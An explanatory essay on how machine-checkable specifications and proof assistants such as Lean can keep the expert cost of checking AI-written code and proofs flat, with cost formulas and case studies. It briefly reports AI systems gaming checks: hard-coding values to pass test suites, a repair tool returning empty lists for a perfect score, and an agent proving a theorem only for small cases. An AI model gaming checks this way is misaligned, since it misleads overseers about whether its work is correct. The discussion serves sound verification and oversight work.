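# Turning expert judgments into machine-checkable specifications to keep checking costs flat

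## The idea: experts write the check instead of reading every output

A machine-checkable specification states what an output must satisfy, precisely enough for a computer to test it. Programmers have written loose specifications for decades, mostly as tests, and a much smaller group of engineers and mathematicians has written strict ones that cover every possible case. The subject has become pressing because AI systems now produce code and proofs faster than qualified reviewers can read them. One response is for an expert to write down once what a correct output looks like and have a machine check every later output against that description.

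The problem is clearest at software companies, because they record who reviewed what. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company whose chief technology officer had told them to double their output with AI. The company measured output in pull requests, proposed changes to a codebase that a colleague normally reads before they are added. Pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 level while the pool of reviewers grew 1.5 times, so each reviewer faced about twice the load. The share of pull requests on which a human reviewer wrote any comment fell from about 39% to 21%, and the median length of a pull request rose from 35 lines to 61. The share that developers later had to undo did not rise, but He and colleagues point out that this measure misses many kinds of defect.

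That company filled the gap mostly with AI reviewers. It is unclear how much this helps. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company and found that those who used AI for review had no less trouble keeping up with the volume. Of the developers asked about their own reviewing, 71% said it had shifted towards higher-level matters such as design and intent, which a specification is meant to put in writing.

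In mathematics, the main obstacle to checking is difficulty rather than volume. Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is about 129 pages long, and specialists needed months to verify it, as Bailey (2026) recounts in *AI software completes a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem*. The first version, from 1993, contained an error.

Checking cost is "flat" if expert hours stay level as outputs become more numerous, longer or harder. A specification might keep the cost flat in one of these respects but not another. For example, a single definition of correct sorting works for a thousand sorting programs, but it doesn't help check a program that does something else.

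### The pipeline

The expert starts with a judgment that may be partly tacit, such as the kind that lets an experienced engineer see that a result is wrong. The expert then writes that judgment down as a specification, a set of explicit conditions. A program called a verifier tests each output against the conditions and accepts or rejects it. If the output is rejected, the AI system tries again, and nobody has to read the failed attempt.

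Experts spend time on the first two stages, and on repairs when the conditions turn out to be wrong. The total time depends largely on how many outputs each specification serves. In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, Leo de Moura (2026) expects specification to become the core of engineering work as AI takes over the rest. De Moura created Lean, a proof assistant, which is software for writing mathematical statements and proofs and checking them by machine. He also suggests a shortcut for the second stage, which is to write a slow program that is obviously correct and require the AI to prove that its fast program always gives the same results.

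### Four kinds of check on a sorting function

A sorting function takes a list of numbers and returns the same numbers in increasing order. It is one of the simplest programs whose specification takes some care to write.

The weakest check is a unit test, which runs the program on one input and compares the result with a known answer. *Sort*, a chapter of the textbook series Software Foundations, includes a test that gives the function the list 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, 9, 2, 6, 5, 3, 5 and requires it to return 1, 1, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 5, 5, 6, 9. The second list is the test oracle, the part of the test that defines the correct result. A program that always returned those eleven numbers would pass. De Moura reports a similar case, in which a C compiler written by AI agents hard-codes values to satisfy its test suite.

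In property-based testing, the expert writes a general rule instead of working out the right answer for each input. The rule describes the permitted inputs and a condition that should hold for all of them, such as "each number in the output is at least as large as the one before it". The testing software then generates many inputs and searches for one that breaks the condition. *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, 2025) reports that finding a meaningful property often takes considerable expertise and time, and gives this as the reason programmers use the method less than ordinary tests. The method is also still a form of testing, which can show the presence of bugs but never their absence, as Edsger Dijkstra said in a remark that The Peterman Post used to open an interview with de Moura.

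To show the absence of bugs, the verifier has to reason about the program's text instead of running it. The expert writes a precondition (what the program may assume about its input) and a postcondition (what it must guarantee about its result), and the verifier tries to prove that the postcondition holds for every input the precondition allows. Filliâtre's *Insertion sort (arrays)* does this for a standard sorting method. The postcondition takes two lines, one requiring the array to be in order and the other requiring it to be a rearrangement of the original array.

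The last kind of check is a theorem in a proof assistant. *Certification of Bilateral Patience Sort in Theorema and Rocq* (2026) uses one called Rocq to state that, for every list, the function's output is a permutation of that list and is in increasing order. Filliâtre's postcondition also covers every input, but with a proof assistant a sceptic has to trust less software. Program verifiers usually hand the reasoning to an automatic solver, a large program that returns yes or no. A proof assistant requires a complete written proof, and a small core program called the kernel checks each step. A proof assistant can also express almost any mathematical claim, including claims about the specification. For example, *Sort* defines "in order" in two ways and includes an exercise to prove that the definitions agree.

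### What "the output is in order" leaves out

Suppose the expert writes only the first condition, that the output is in order. A program that ignores its input and returns an empty list satisfies it, because an empty list has no two numbers out of order. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes a case where this happened. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Labs gave a buggy sorting program to GenProg, a system that repairs code by making random changes and keeping the versions that pass more tests. Their tests measured whether the output was in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list and received a perfect score.

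Proving that the output is in order would not have exposed the fault, because the empty-list program's output is in order for every input. The proof is very short in any proof assistant. The unit test with eleven numbers would have caught the fault. A proof extends a check to every input, but it doesn't make the check any stricter about each output.

The repair is to add that the output contains the same items as the input. Even this needs care. Among the example properties that Maaz and colleagues give their bug-finding agent is that the *set* of items in the output equals the set in the input. That is true of every correct sorting function, but sets ignore repeats, so a program that turned 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3 would satisfy it and would be in order as well. The full condition has to count. For an input list *l* and a sorting function *f*, the specification is:

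- for any two positions *i* < *j* in *f*(*l*), the number at *i* is at most the number at *j*;
- for every number *x*, *x* occurs exactly as many times in *f*(*l*) as in *l*.

Neither line is enough alone. A program that returns its input unchanged meets the second but fails the first. *Week 9*, a chapter of a university course on Lean, has a correct formal definition, but its prose wrongly gives the empty list as an example of something that satisfies only the second condition. The empty list satisfies that condition only when the input is also empty. The mistake is harmless but easy for a reader to miss.

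For lists of whole numbers, the two lines together allow exactly one output for each input, so no program can satisfy them and return the wrong list. They don't constrain other properties, such as speed. A program that tried every possible arrangement until it found one in order would meet the specification but be far too slow to use on a list of fifty numbers. An expert who cares about speed has to add a requirement for it.

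### Why finding a proof is hard and checking one is mechanical

A formal proof is a series of steps, each of which must follow from earlier ones by a fixed set of rules. To check it, a program confirms that each step obeys the rules. This takes no insight, and the work grows roughly with the proof's length.

Finding a proof means choosing its steps, and the choices multiply. With ten possible moves at each point, there are 10<sup>50</sup> possible sequences for a fifty-step proof, while the checker has only fifty steps to examine. People and AI systems don't search blindly, but they need a source of guidance. Filliâtre's proof about insertion sort gives an example. Insertion sort picks up one number and shifts others along to make room for it. Halfway through the shift, one number is in the array twice and the number being inserted is missing, so the array is not a rearrangement of the original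 and the obvious line of proof fails. The proof instead uses a loop invariant, a fact that stays true on every pass: if the missing number were put back at the current position, the result would be a rearrangement of the original. Somebody had to think of this invariant, but confirming it is routine once it is written down.

So nobody needs to trust the person or program that found the proof. De Moura describes the kernel of a good proof assistant as a few thousand lines of code, small enough for people to audit completely. In the interview *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?* (Lorica, 2026), he adds that Lean users can export a proof and run it through separate checkers, two of which have been formally verified. An expert who accepts a theorem on this basis has to understand its statement but does not have to follow the proof.

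### Meeting a specification and having the right one

Everything so far settles whether an output meets its specification. No proof can show that the specification captures what the expert wanted, because that intent is in the expert's head. *Sort* tells students this and quotes the computer scientist Alan Perlis: "One can't proceed from the informal to the formal by formal means." Fred Brooks wrote in *No Silver Bullet* (1987) that even perfect verification could only establish that a program meets its specification, and that the hardest part of the job was arriving at a complete and consistent specification. The Lean manual similarly warns that its proof checks mean something only if the formal statement matches its intended informal meaning.

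*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) discusses a two-line specification that the language model GPT-4 wrote for a function returning the elements two arrays have in common. It required every element of the result to appear in both arrays, with no repeats. An empty list again passes, whatever the arrays contain, because the specification never requires the shared elements to be included. Expert reviewers missed this gap, which an automatic test later found, and labelled the specification "strong". This is a single example, and it would take experiments to measure how reliably people catch such gaps.

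Larger proofs raise the same issue less starkly. De Moura reports that Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose model, converted the widely used compression library zlib to Lean with minimal human guidance, and proved that decompressing compressed data always returns the original. The theorem assumes that the data is smaller than 2<sup>30</sup> bytes, about a gigabyte. Compression doesn't require that limit; Claude chose it because it was enough to complete the proof. The theorem also doesn't require the compressed data to be smaller than the original, so a "compressor" that stored its input unchanged, with a matching decompressor, could satisfy a theorem of the same form. The Lean version also passed zlib's existing tests, so there is no reason to suspect anything of the kind here. Still, someone who read only "proved correct" would not know about the size limit or that the theorem doesn't require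 smaller output, and only a person who knows what zlib is for can say whether these matter.

### Kleppmann's prediction and his concession

In *Prediction*, the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann (2025) argued that AI would move formal verification, the practice of proving programs correct, from the fringe into mainstream software engineering. He starts with how expensive verification has been. The verified operating-system kernel seL4 had 8,700 lines of C code in 2009, and proving it correct took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, or half a working day for every line of C. He guesses that only a few hundred people in the world could do such work. For most systems the bugs cost less than the proofs would have, so companies reasonably put up with the bugs.

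Kleppmann argues that language models change both sides of that calculation. They make proofs much less work to write, and they produce a large volume of code that somebody would otherwise have to review. Fabrications do little harm here because the proof checker rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again. When he wrote, specialists still had to guide the process, and he expected full automation within a few years. The evidence on proof-writing since then supports him. The zlib result came within three months, and Bailey reports that Claude had completed a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem by September 2026.

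Kleppmann also concedes that as proof becomes automatic, the challenge moves to defining the specification, since someone still has to know that the properties proved are the ones they cared about. He says that reading and writing specifications still takes expertise and careful thought, but he counts the change as progress because writing a specification is far easier than writing a proof by hand. That is surely right, but for saving expert hours, the relevant comparison is with reading the output, or skimming it and hoping it is correct. Most organisations face that alternative, and hardly anyone was writing proofs by hand.

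Sceptics doubt that writing the specification is the easy part. In 1979, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis's *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* cited the complexity of specifying real programs. *A sufficiently detailed spec is code* (Haskell for all, 2026) calls it a misconception that specifications are simpler than the code they describe. The verification company Galois spent several years trying to formalise the PDF format, which has a well-maintained published standard. According to its *Specifications Don't Exist*, the result matched neither what real PDF readers do nor any agreed view of what they should do.

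The opposing claim is that nobody can write a precise and coherent specification outside a few tidy domains such as compilers and cryptography, and that even there, getting it right uses up the expert attention it was meant to save. If so, proofs that are easy to produce will only move the bottleneck from reading outputs to writing and reviewing specifications. Whether this is true depends on how many hours specifications take and how often they turn out to be wrong.

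## How expert hours add up under reading and under specification

Whether a specification saves expert time is partly a matter of arithmetic. Suppose there are *N* outputs to judge and an expert takes *r* hours to read each one. Reading them all takes *N·r* hours. The alternative has four costs:

- *w*, the hours it takes to write the specification;
- *v*, the hours other people need to review it;
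- *m*, the hours that later repairs take;
- *N·u·r*, the reading that remains, where *u* is the share of the judging that the specification leaves to people.

For instance, a verifier might decide whether a program gives correct results, while an expert still reads the program to see whether colleagues could maintain it. The two approaches cost the same when

*N·r* = *w* + *v* + *m* + *N·u·r*

Moving the last term to the left and dividing by *r*(1 − *u*) gives the break-even number of outputs:

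*N* = (*w* + *v* + *m*) / (*r*(1 − *u*))

### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that reading takes 2 hours per output. Writing the specification takes 40 hours, reviewing it 20 and repairing it 20, and experts still do a tenth of the judging, or 0.2 hours per output. The specification then takes 80 hours and saves 1.8 hours per output, so it starts to save time overall at the 45th output (80 / 1.8 ≈ 44.4). For 10,000 outputs, this approach takes 2,080 hours, compared with 20,000 for reading everything. The judging that experts still do takes up 2,000 of those 2,080 hours.

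| Share left to people (*u*) | Break-even number of outputs | Hours for 10,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 80 |
| 0.01 | 41 | 280 |
| 0.1 | 45 | 2,080 |
| 0.5 | 80 | 10,080 |

The leftover share *u* has little effect on the break-even point unless it is large, but beyond that point it largely determines the total hours. With *u* at 0.1, doubling the hours for writing, review and repair adds 80 hours to the total, while halving *u* removes 1,000. However many outputs there are, the total is always at least *u* times the hours needed to read them all. Total hours therefore stay strictly flat only if *u* is zero or the organisation leaves the remainder unread.

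It is hard to say how large *u* is in practice, but METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) gives a rough idea for ordinary software. METR, which evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers of three open-source projects to review 296 AI-written code changes from a benchmark that grades changes by running tests. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed. They also accepted only 68% of a set of human-written changes that the projects had already merged, so METR adjusted its scores to account for this. The rejection rate doesn't give *u* directly, because nobody knows in advance which changes are bad, and a maintainer therefore has to review all of them, even if the tests make each review quicker.

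Zietsman (2026) argues for handing the leftover reading to AI reviewers, because the defects that specifications can't catch form a limited and well-defined group. His own small experiments suggest some caution. In one, four AI reviewers looked at five functions, each with a planted bug that broke a convention of some specialist field. One function swapped the fuel reserves that aviation rules require for jet and piston aircraft. Claude reviewed it five times and declared the swapped values correct each time, while Google's Gemini caught the swap every time. None of the four noticed a violation of a rule about medical diagnosis codes. Prewritten test scenarios caught all five bugs, but they targeted those exact bugs, so the result doesn't show how often a real specification would catch such bugs. The experiments do suggest that AI review is weakest where the relevant knowledge is obscure,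 which is also where an expert's reading is most valuable.

The formula also simplifies by treating *m* as a fixed sum, but repairs may continue if AI systems learn to exploit gaps in the specification. It also treats all expert hours as equal. According to *Trust the Spec, Not the Code* (2026), few engineers can write or even read specifications in traditional formal notations, so an hour of *w* or *v* may be much harder to find than an hour of ordinary code review.

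### Flat in number, in length and in difficulty

Expert hours most plausibly stay flat as the number of outputs grows when a single requirement applies to all of them. *After Cheap Discovery* (2026), an essay on software vulnerabilities, describes adopting a specification that rules out a category of bug as a one-time decision for an organisation, after which nobody has to decide which bugs of that kind to fix first. Hours grow with the number of outputs when *u* is substantial, as in the example above, or when the outputs answer different questions.

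*Trust the Spec, Not the Code* gives a favourable example from online banking of how a specification's length can stay flat as code grows. Adding scheduled and recurring transfers makes the transfer operation much larger, but the central invariant (a condition that every operation must preserve) and its proof stay the same size. However, because the invariant predates these features, it can't establish whether a recurring payment goes out on the right day. Someone has to specify that separately or check it by reading the code.

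The length of a fix can also be the wrong thing to measure, because the work can grow with how much the specification has to describe. *SWE-Proof* (2026), which tests whether language models can fix real software issues and prove the fixes correct, compares several specifications of the same one-line fix. Verification takes 3.5 seconds of machine time with a specification that describes only the object being changed, and 19.9 seconds with one that also describes the object's surroundings, including who is entitled to use it. The fuller specification was also harder to write, and auditing it took twenty trial implementations instead of nine.

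A good specification can stay the same while the work behind it gets much harder. An article from Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, uses a function that finds the whole-number square root *r* of a number *N*, with the postcondition *r*² ≤ *N* < (*r* + 1)². The article's program counts upwards until it reaches the answer. A far more ingenious program would have to satisfy the same postcondition, so the expert would have nothing more to read. Fermat's Last Theorem is a more extreme example from mathematics, with a short statement and an enormous proof.

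But harder tasks often involve things that are harder to state. The system *Specula* (2026) uses AI to write formal models of existing software and search them for bugs. Across the systems it checked, computing cost was more closely related to the software's complexity than to its size. For some goals, nobody has a usable statement, so *u* is close to 1. In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) had AI agents write and verify security software, including a messaging program with a graphical interface. Philipp notes that no formal proof could establish that the interface was smooth or acceptable to look at.

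### When every task needs its own specification

Much expert work consists of one-off tasks, each with a different definition of success. If *w*, *v* and *m* now stand for the hours per task, the total for *N* tasks is *N*(*w* + *v* + *m* + *u·r*), and *N* drops out of the comparison with reading. The specification pays only if

*w* + *v* + *m* < *r*(1 − *u*)

Stating the task and getting the statement right must take less time than the judging they replace. With the illustrative figures for *r* and *u*, the limit is 1.8 hours per task. The 80-hour specification from the worked example far exceeds that limit, so it would not save time however many such tasks there were.

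Experts can meet this condition in two ways, by specifying less or by having AI draft the specification. Lahiri recommends targeted specifications where a request is most likely to be ambiguous, and fuller ones where reliability matters more. Targeted specifications lower *w* and raise *u*, which is often a sensible trade for a single task but a poor one for a specification that will serve thousands of outputs. If AI drafting took none of the expert's time and repairs were rare, the condition would reduce to *v* < *r*(1 − *u*), and would depend on whether a person can review the specification faster than the output. This is clearly possible for a famous theorem, but may well not be for a routine change to a program, particularly if the specification has to describe the program's surroundings.

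### What seL4 cost

The best records of what a large specification costs come from seL4, the verified operating-system kernel in Kleppmann's argument. (An operating-system kernel is the innermost part of an operating system, which controls what other programs can do. It is unrelated to the kernel of a proof assistant.) The seL4 team wrote an abstract specification of what each operation should do. It also had a more detailed, executable specification, which software translated from a prototype. The team then proved that the executable specification agreed with the abstract one and that the C code agreed with the executable one. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, estimate the effort as follows:

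| Work | Effort |
|---|---|
| Writing the abstract specification | 4 person-months |
| Setting up the executable specification | 3 person-months |
| Proving that the executable specification meets the abstract one | 8 person-years |
| Proving that the C code meets the executable specification | 3 person-years |
| Building general proof tools and libraries | 9 person-years |

The proof of seL4 itself took 11 person-years, or a little over a quarter of a working day per line of C. Kleppmann gives the usual figures of 20 person-years, or half a day per line of C, and 200,000 lines of proof. Gernot Heiser, one of the kernel's developers, objects to these figures in *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* (2025), on the blog microkerneldude. The 20 years include tools that other projects can reuse, and the team wrote only 165,000 of the lines by hand.

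On either count, the seven person-months spent writing the specifications were only about 3% of the total work. But the abstract specification is long. Heiser puts it at 4,900 lines, more than half the length of the C code. For CertiKOS, another verified kernel, the specification is about a fifth as long as the code, and for one unnamed system on the same list it is longer than the code. Line counts in different languages are only loosely comparable, and the seL4 team found its abstract specification much simpler to reason about than the C. Even so, a specification can be far too long for an expert to check in a few minutes.

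The seven months also exclude much of the work of getting the specifications right. Klein and colleagues report that the first stage of proof led to some 300 changes in the abstract specification and 200 in the executable one. About half related to bugs in the algorithms or design, such as missing checks on user input. The rest made the proof easier. The hours spent on these changes appear in the accounts as proof effort, although many would count as *v* or *m* in the formula.

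The time needed to verify a change depended on how far it reached into the rest of the kernel. Small optimisations that took a day to program took two or three days to verify. One new system call took a day to build and less than a week to re-verify. Adding "reply capabilities", which are single-use permissions to answer a message, affected less than 5% of the code but broke assumptions throughout the proof, and re-verification took about a person-year. Later, proving that the kernel keeps information confidential required revising the abstract specification and updating the existing proofs, which took another 18.5 person-months.

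By 2014 the team was maintaining 480,000 lines of proofs and specifications. In return, it no longer had to fix implementation bugs in the verified code, and fixing such bugs is a large part of maintaining most software. The work continues, and the seL4 Foundation has announced a proof of confidentiality for 64-bit Arm processors. People still have to make some judgments. The researcher Rob Sison points out that what developers would expect from reading seL4's manual is "not quite yet what's been proved".

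### Separating proof labour from specification labour

The formula leaves out proof, on the assumption that machines do that work. For seL4, a term for proof would have been far larger than any other. Matichuk, Murray and colleagues (2015), in *Empirical Study Towards a Leading Indicator for Cost of Formal Software Verification*, found that the length of a proof rises with the square of the length of the statement, so a statement twice as long needs about four times as much proof. Heiser calculates that, in an idealised case, splitting a system into ten independent modules would cut the total to a tenth, but doubts that this would help seL4, where almost everything connects to everything else. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (November 2026) still listed the scale of proofs among the main reasons why formal methods have struggled to make a practical impact.

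AI is now taking over this labour. To verify Dafny's square-root function, for example, the verifier needs a loop invariant, *r*² ≤ *N*, as well as the postcondition. A person has to check the postcondition because it records what the user wants, but nobody needs to review the invariant because the verifier checks it.

AI already saves a lot of time on larger projects. According to Lean (2026), the computer scientist Ilya Sergey used Claude to verify the borrow checker of Move, a language for smart contracts, in 27 working days. A borrow checker is the part of a compiler that checks how programs share data. The estimate without AI was five to six months. Philipp reports that an implementation of FrodoKEM, an encryption scheme, took about six hours of human supervision, compared with six weeks for a junior developer doing comparable work by hand. After allowing for review and the time spent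 preparing the agents' instructions, Philipp estimates the saving at a factor of 20 to 40, but calls this single comparison illustrative.

Part of that saving comes from proving less. The FrodoKEM proof establishes that the program won't crash or read outside its memory, but not that it encrypts correctly. One routine passed every proof even though it was right only for the scheme's smallest setting, and the error was found by tests with known answers. Philipp's supervisor wrote no code, specifications or proofs, and Philipp concludes that the human's main remaining job is to check the specification against the published standard.

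The agents' work on xv6, a small teaching operating system, took more human attention. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) reports that verifying the xv6 kernel took two people 102 days and 6,058 prompts. The agents ran for 2,153 hours, or about 21 minutes per prompt. Most prompts were brief orders to finish a particular proof. In the long ones, the researchers made design decisions, telling an agent which abstraction to use or rejecting one it had proposed. Those decisions are closer to specification than to proof, and the need for human input will probably be slowest to disappear there.

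AI can also reduce *w*. *Specula* checked 48 systems in a median of 3.69 hours and for $57 each, whereas experts have needed months to write such models by hand. That leaves *v*, *m* and the remaining reading. *Agentic Proof-Oriented Programming*, by the developers of the verification language F*, warns that agents can produce far more work than people can review.

Experts may also have to review a specification more than once. When a proof fails, people can make it pass by fixing the program or by weakening the specification. *After Cheap Discovery* warns that weakening a specification under pressure to release looks like ordinary engineering judgement, and recommends reviewing every change to a specification as carefully as a change to code. On seL4, the people doing the proofs discussed such changes with the designers as they worked. If agents do the proofs, somebody has to set aside time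 to review the changes. At an hour each, reviewing the 300 changes to seL4's abstract specification would take about two person-months, half as long as the specification took to write.

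## Proof checking in mathematics

In mathematics, the specification is the statement of a theorem, which is often far shorter than its proof. This makes mathematics the easiest field in which to keep checking effort flat as outputs get longer and harder.

### How Lean checks a proof

Lean treats a statement, such as "if A and B are true, then B and A are true", as a type, which describes a kind of object. It treats a proof of the statement as an object of that type. Checking the proof is then much like checking that a program passes a number to a function that expects a number.

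1. The user writes the statement as A ∧ B → B ∧ A. Lean confirms that every symbol has a definition and that the parts fit together. A false statement can pass this step.
2. The user supplies a proof, usually as a series of short commands called tactics. Lean expands them into a proof term, which spells out every step. Here the term is a function that takes a proof of "A and B", splits it into its two halves and returns them in the opposite order.
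3. The kernel works out the type of the term. This function turns a proof of "A and B" into a proof of "B and A", so its type is A ∧ B → B ∧ A.
4. The kernel compares that type with the statement and accepts the proof if they match. If the function returned the halves in their original order, its type would be A ∧ B → A ∧ B, and the kernel would reject it.
5. The command `#print axioms` lists the axioms that the proof depends on, which are statements it assumes without proof.

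This example needs no axioms. Most mathematics in Lean uses at least one of three standard axioms. `propext` makes two statements equal when each implies the other, `Quot.sound` lets a proof treat equivalent objects as equal, and `Classical.choice` lets it pick an element from any collection that isn't empty. Any other name on the list means the proof assumes something extra.

A longer proof takes more machine time to check, but it doesn't lengthen the statement or the list of axioms, which are what the expert reads.

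### The formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem

Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem tested this on a very large scale. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*<sup>*n*</sup> + *b*<sup>*n*</sup> = *c*<sup>*n*</sup> when *n* is a whole number greater than 2. Dozens of Claude agents began work on 7 August 2026 and proved the last remaining step on 17 August. The figures below come from Anthropic's announcement and its technical companion, *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*.

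| | |
|---|---|
| Time | 11 days |
| Lean code | about 13 million lines (10.5 million without generated boilerplate) |
| Intermediate theorems | about 30,300 proved, 29,511 used in the final proof |
| Model output | about six billion tokens (short pieces of text) |
| Axioms | Lean's three standard ones |
| Time to build the whole proof | 5 hours 52 minutes on 96 processor cores |

People wrote no mathematics for the run, and no Lean except the one-line statement of the goal. Tianyi Peng, the Anthropic researcher who started the project, occasionally suggested what to do next. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* calculates that six billion tokens would cost $300,000 at the list price of a comparable model, though Anthropic's own costs were probably lower.

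The agents followed a 1995 account of Wiles's argument. The argument assumes that a solution exists, builds a curve from it, and shows that the curve would have to correspond to a mathematical object that doesn't exist. The agents also adapted 106 files from two human-led projects, one of which had already covered small exponents that Claude's main argument doesn't.

The agents also wrote the intermediate statements, and some of these were false. On the last day, a reviewing agent judged a lemma true, but another agent found a counterexample by working through a case that the reviewer had only argued about. If nobody had noticed the error, the agents might have wasted days trying to prove the lemma, but the kernel would not have accepted a proof of it.

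Anthropic's team then recompiled all 29,511 theorems and built them as a single Lean project, which fails to build if the final theorem depends on any axiom beyond the standard three. A tool called comparator compared the theorem's statement with a reference file that uses only Mathlib, Lean's main community library, and confirmed that it matches the statement already in Mathlib. The build separately derived Mathlib's own version of the theorem. Comparator also ran the whole proof through the kernel again. Finally, nanoda, a separate kernel written in another programming language, accepted every part of the proof.

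The most informed outside assessment comes from Kevin Buzzard, who leads a five-year project at Imperial College London to formalise a more modern proof of the same theorem. His computer ran out of memory when he tried to compile the code. He told Anthropic that he could make no claims about the proof until he had seen it compile, and Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 cores. He reports in a blog post, Xena's *FLT* (2026), that he compiled the proof, ran comparator on it, and found that it "checks out". Compiling it took nearly 20 times as long as compiling Mathlib.

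Buzzard also looked for signs of cheating. According to The Next Web, he had an agent flag every line that was neither a definition nor a proof, and then inspected the roughly 100 lines it found, which defined a harmless convenience command. An expert could therefore vouch for 13 million lines after reading a tiny fraction of them.

Buzzard concludes that we learn "essentially nothing" about the mathematics from the work. He was already 99.9% sure that the theorem's proof was right. He is much more excited by what it shows about formalisation. If AI can formalise thousands of pages of literature in 11 days, he expects it to start formalising new research as mathematicians produce it, which would make refereeing papers far less painful.

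### How Prove2Me divided the work

Claude's first attempts failed. The agents made some early progress, then lost track of the project's state and stopped collaborating effectively. They succeeded after Anthropic switched to Prove2Me, a platform that Peng and his collaborators at Columbia University had designed. Its basic design decision is to store statements separately from proofs (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026, *Prove2Me*).

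The platform stores each theorem as a statement that nobody can edit. To prove it, an agent submits a file containing a theorem of exactly the same type, with no placeholders and no new axioms. The file may rely on other statements on the platform, including ones that nobody has proved yet. In that case, it shows that the original theorem is true if those statements are, and each unproved statement becomes a separate task that any agent can take on. When agents have proved all of them, the platform marks the original theorem as proved.

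One project formalised the proof of the sensitivity conjecture, which concerns networks formed by the corners of a many-dimensional cube. An agent reduced the main theorem to three lemmas about matrices and a small helper result. Elsewhere, an agent relied on a statement that a second agent disproved. The agent that had relied on it added the missing condition, and the corrected statement went into the finished proof.

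In each project, people check only the main goal, the definitions it depends on and a list of milestone lemmas. An agent can draft these, but a person has to confirm each statement individually. The intermediate lemmas don't need this review, because a badly chosen lemma can't make the kernel accept a false goal.

Chen and colleagues also try to make this review possible for people who can't read Lean. A separate agent, which sees the Lean code but not the original source, translates the code back into ordinary mathematics. The reviewer then compares the translation with the source. In one case, the translation made it explicit that a statement about factorials also covered *n* = 0, which is easy to miss in the code. This saves specialist time, but the reviewer has to trust the agent's translation, which the kernel doesn't check.

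The machine work is cheap. Six agents on two consumer subscriptions formalised a textbook on decision-making under uncertainty in 13 days, producing 151,000 lines for about $400. But a reader may want to rely on any theorem in a textbook, so there are many more statements to check than for Fermat's Last Theorem. In *Formalizing Numerical Analysis*, Meek, Ge and colleagues (2026) describe a failure in which their agent was given a textbook theorem about matrices of any size and proved it only for sizes one to seven.

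### What a person still has to read

To know what a checked theorem establishes, a person has to read its final statement, every definition the statement depends on, and the list of axioms. For Fermat's Last Theorem, this is very little reading. *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?* (Asher, 2026) prints the full statement, which takes four lines. The statement requires the exponent to be at least 3 and the other three numbers to be greater than zero. It uses only whole numbers, addition and powers, all of which Lean and Mathlib already define.

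Even a statement this short can be wrong. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a two-line version that looks right but omits the requirement that the numbers be positive. Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so this version is false. Buzzard says any mathematician who knows Lean would spot the mistake.

This mistake would have been found even without a reader, because nobody could have proved the false statement. Mistakes that make a statement too weak are more dangerous. If someone had accidentally required *n* to be both at least 3 and less than 3, the theorem would have been trivially true because no such *n* exists, and the kernel would have accepted a one-line proof.

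*Asking the Right Question* (2026), an essay on using formal methods to oversee AI, uses Fermat's Last Theorem to argue that people need only check whether the formal statement matches the informal one, which it calls "dramatically cheaper than checking a proof". This is clearly right for the final theorem, but not for the intermediate results. Asher compared some of these with the papers they come from and found that several cover only the special cases this proof needs. The project's documentation also warns against citing them as the general theorems whose names they share. Anyone who wants to reuse one also has to read its statement and definitions.

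### When the statement needs thousands of lines

The reading takes much longer when a theorem is about objects that Mathlib doesn't yet define. Someone has to write those definitions, and an error in any of them can change what the theorem means. Buzzard gives two examples:

| Statement | What a reader has to check beyond Mathlib |
|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem | four lines, with no new definitions |
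| Classification of finite simple groups | about 5,600 lines of definitions |
| Hodge conjecture (a statement only, with no proof) | code that relies on over 10,000 lines |

The company Axiom recently announced that its AI system had formally proved the classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Reading the definitions in the formal statement would take 56 hours at an illustrative 100 lines an hour. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases in the catalogue. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system managed to prove it.

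A proof that passes the checker is good evidence against some errors in the definitions but not others. If a definition described the wrong group, the real one would be missing from the catalogue, so the theorem would be false and the proof would fail. But if a definition were so loose that it admitted groups of every kind, the theorem would be easier to prove. A person reading the definitions could catch either error.

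The same issue arises with new results. In September 2026, OpenAI proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down in finite time. This settled one of the Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*, formalising and verifying the argument in Lean took another 17 hours. Roughly, the theorem is that for some smooth starting conditions and forces, no smooth solution exists for all time. The theorem's meaning depends on how "solution" is defined, since an overly demanding definition would make it easy to prove that none exists.

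Experts had already seen a faulty formal version of this problem. In January 2026, users of the Lean forum Lean Zulip (2026) discussed a claimed solution that relied on an existing formal statement. One of them, Tomas Skrivan, remembered the repository as mostly AI-generated and, after reading the definitions, thought the statement was wrong. It is less clear who checked the statement that OpenAI proved. One reader commenting on *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), a post on computer scientist Lance Fortnow's blog Computational Complexity, presumed that somebody had checked it carefully by then, but didn't say who.

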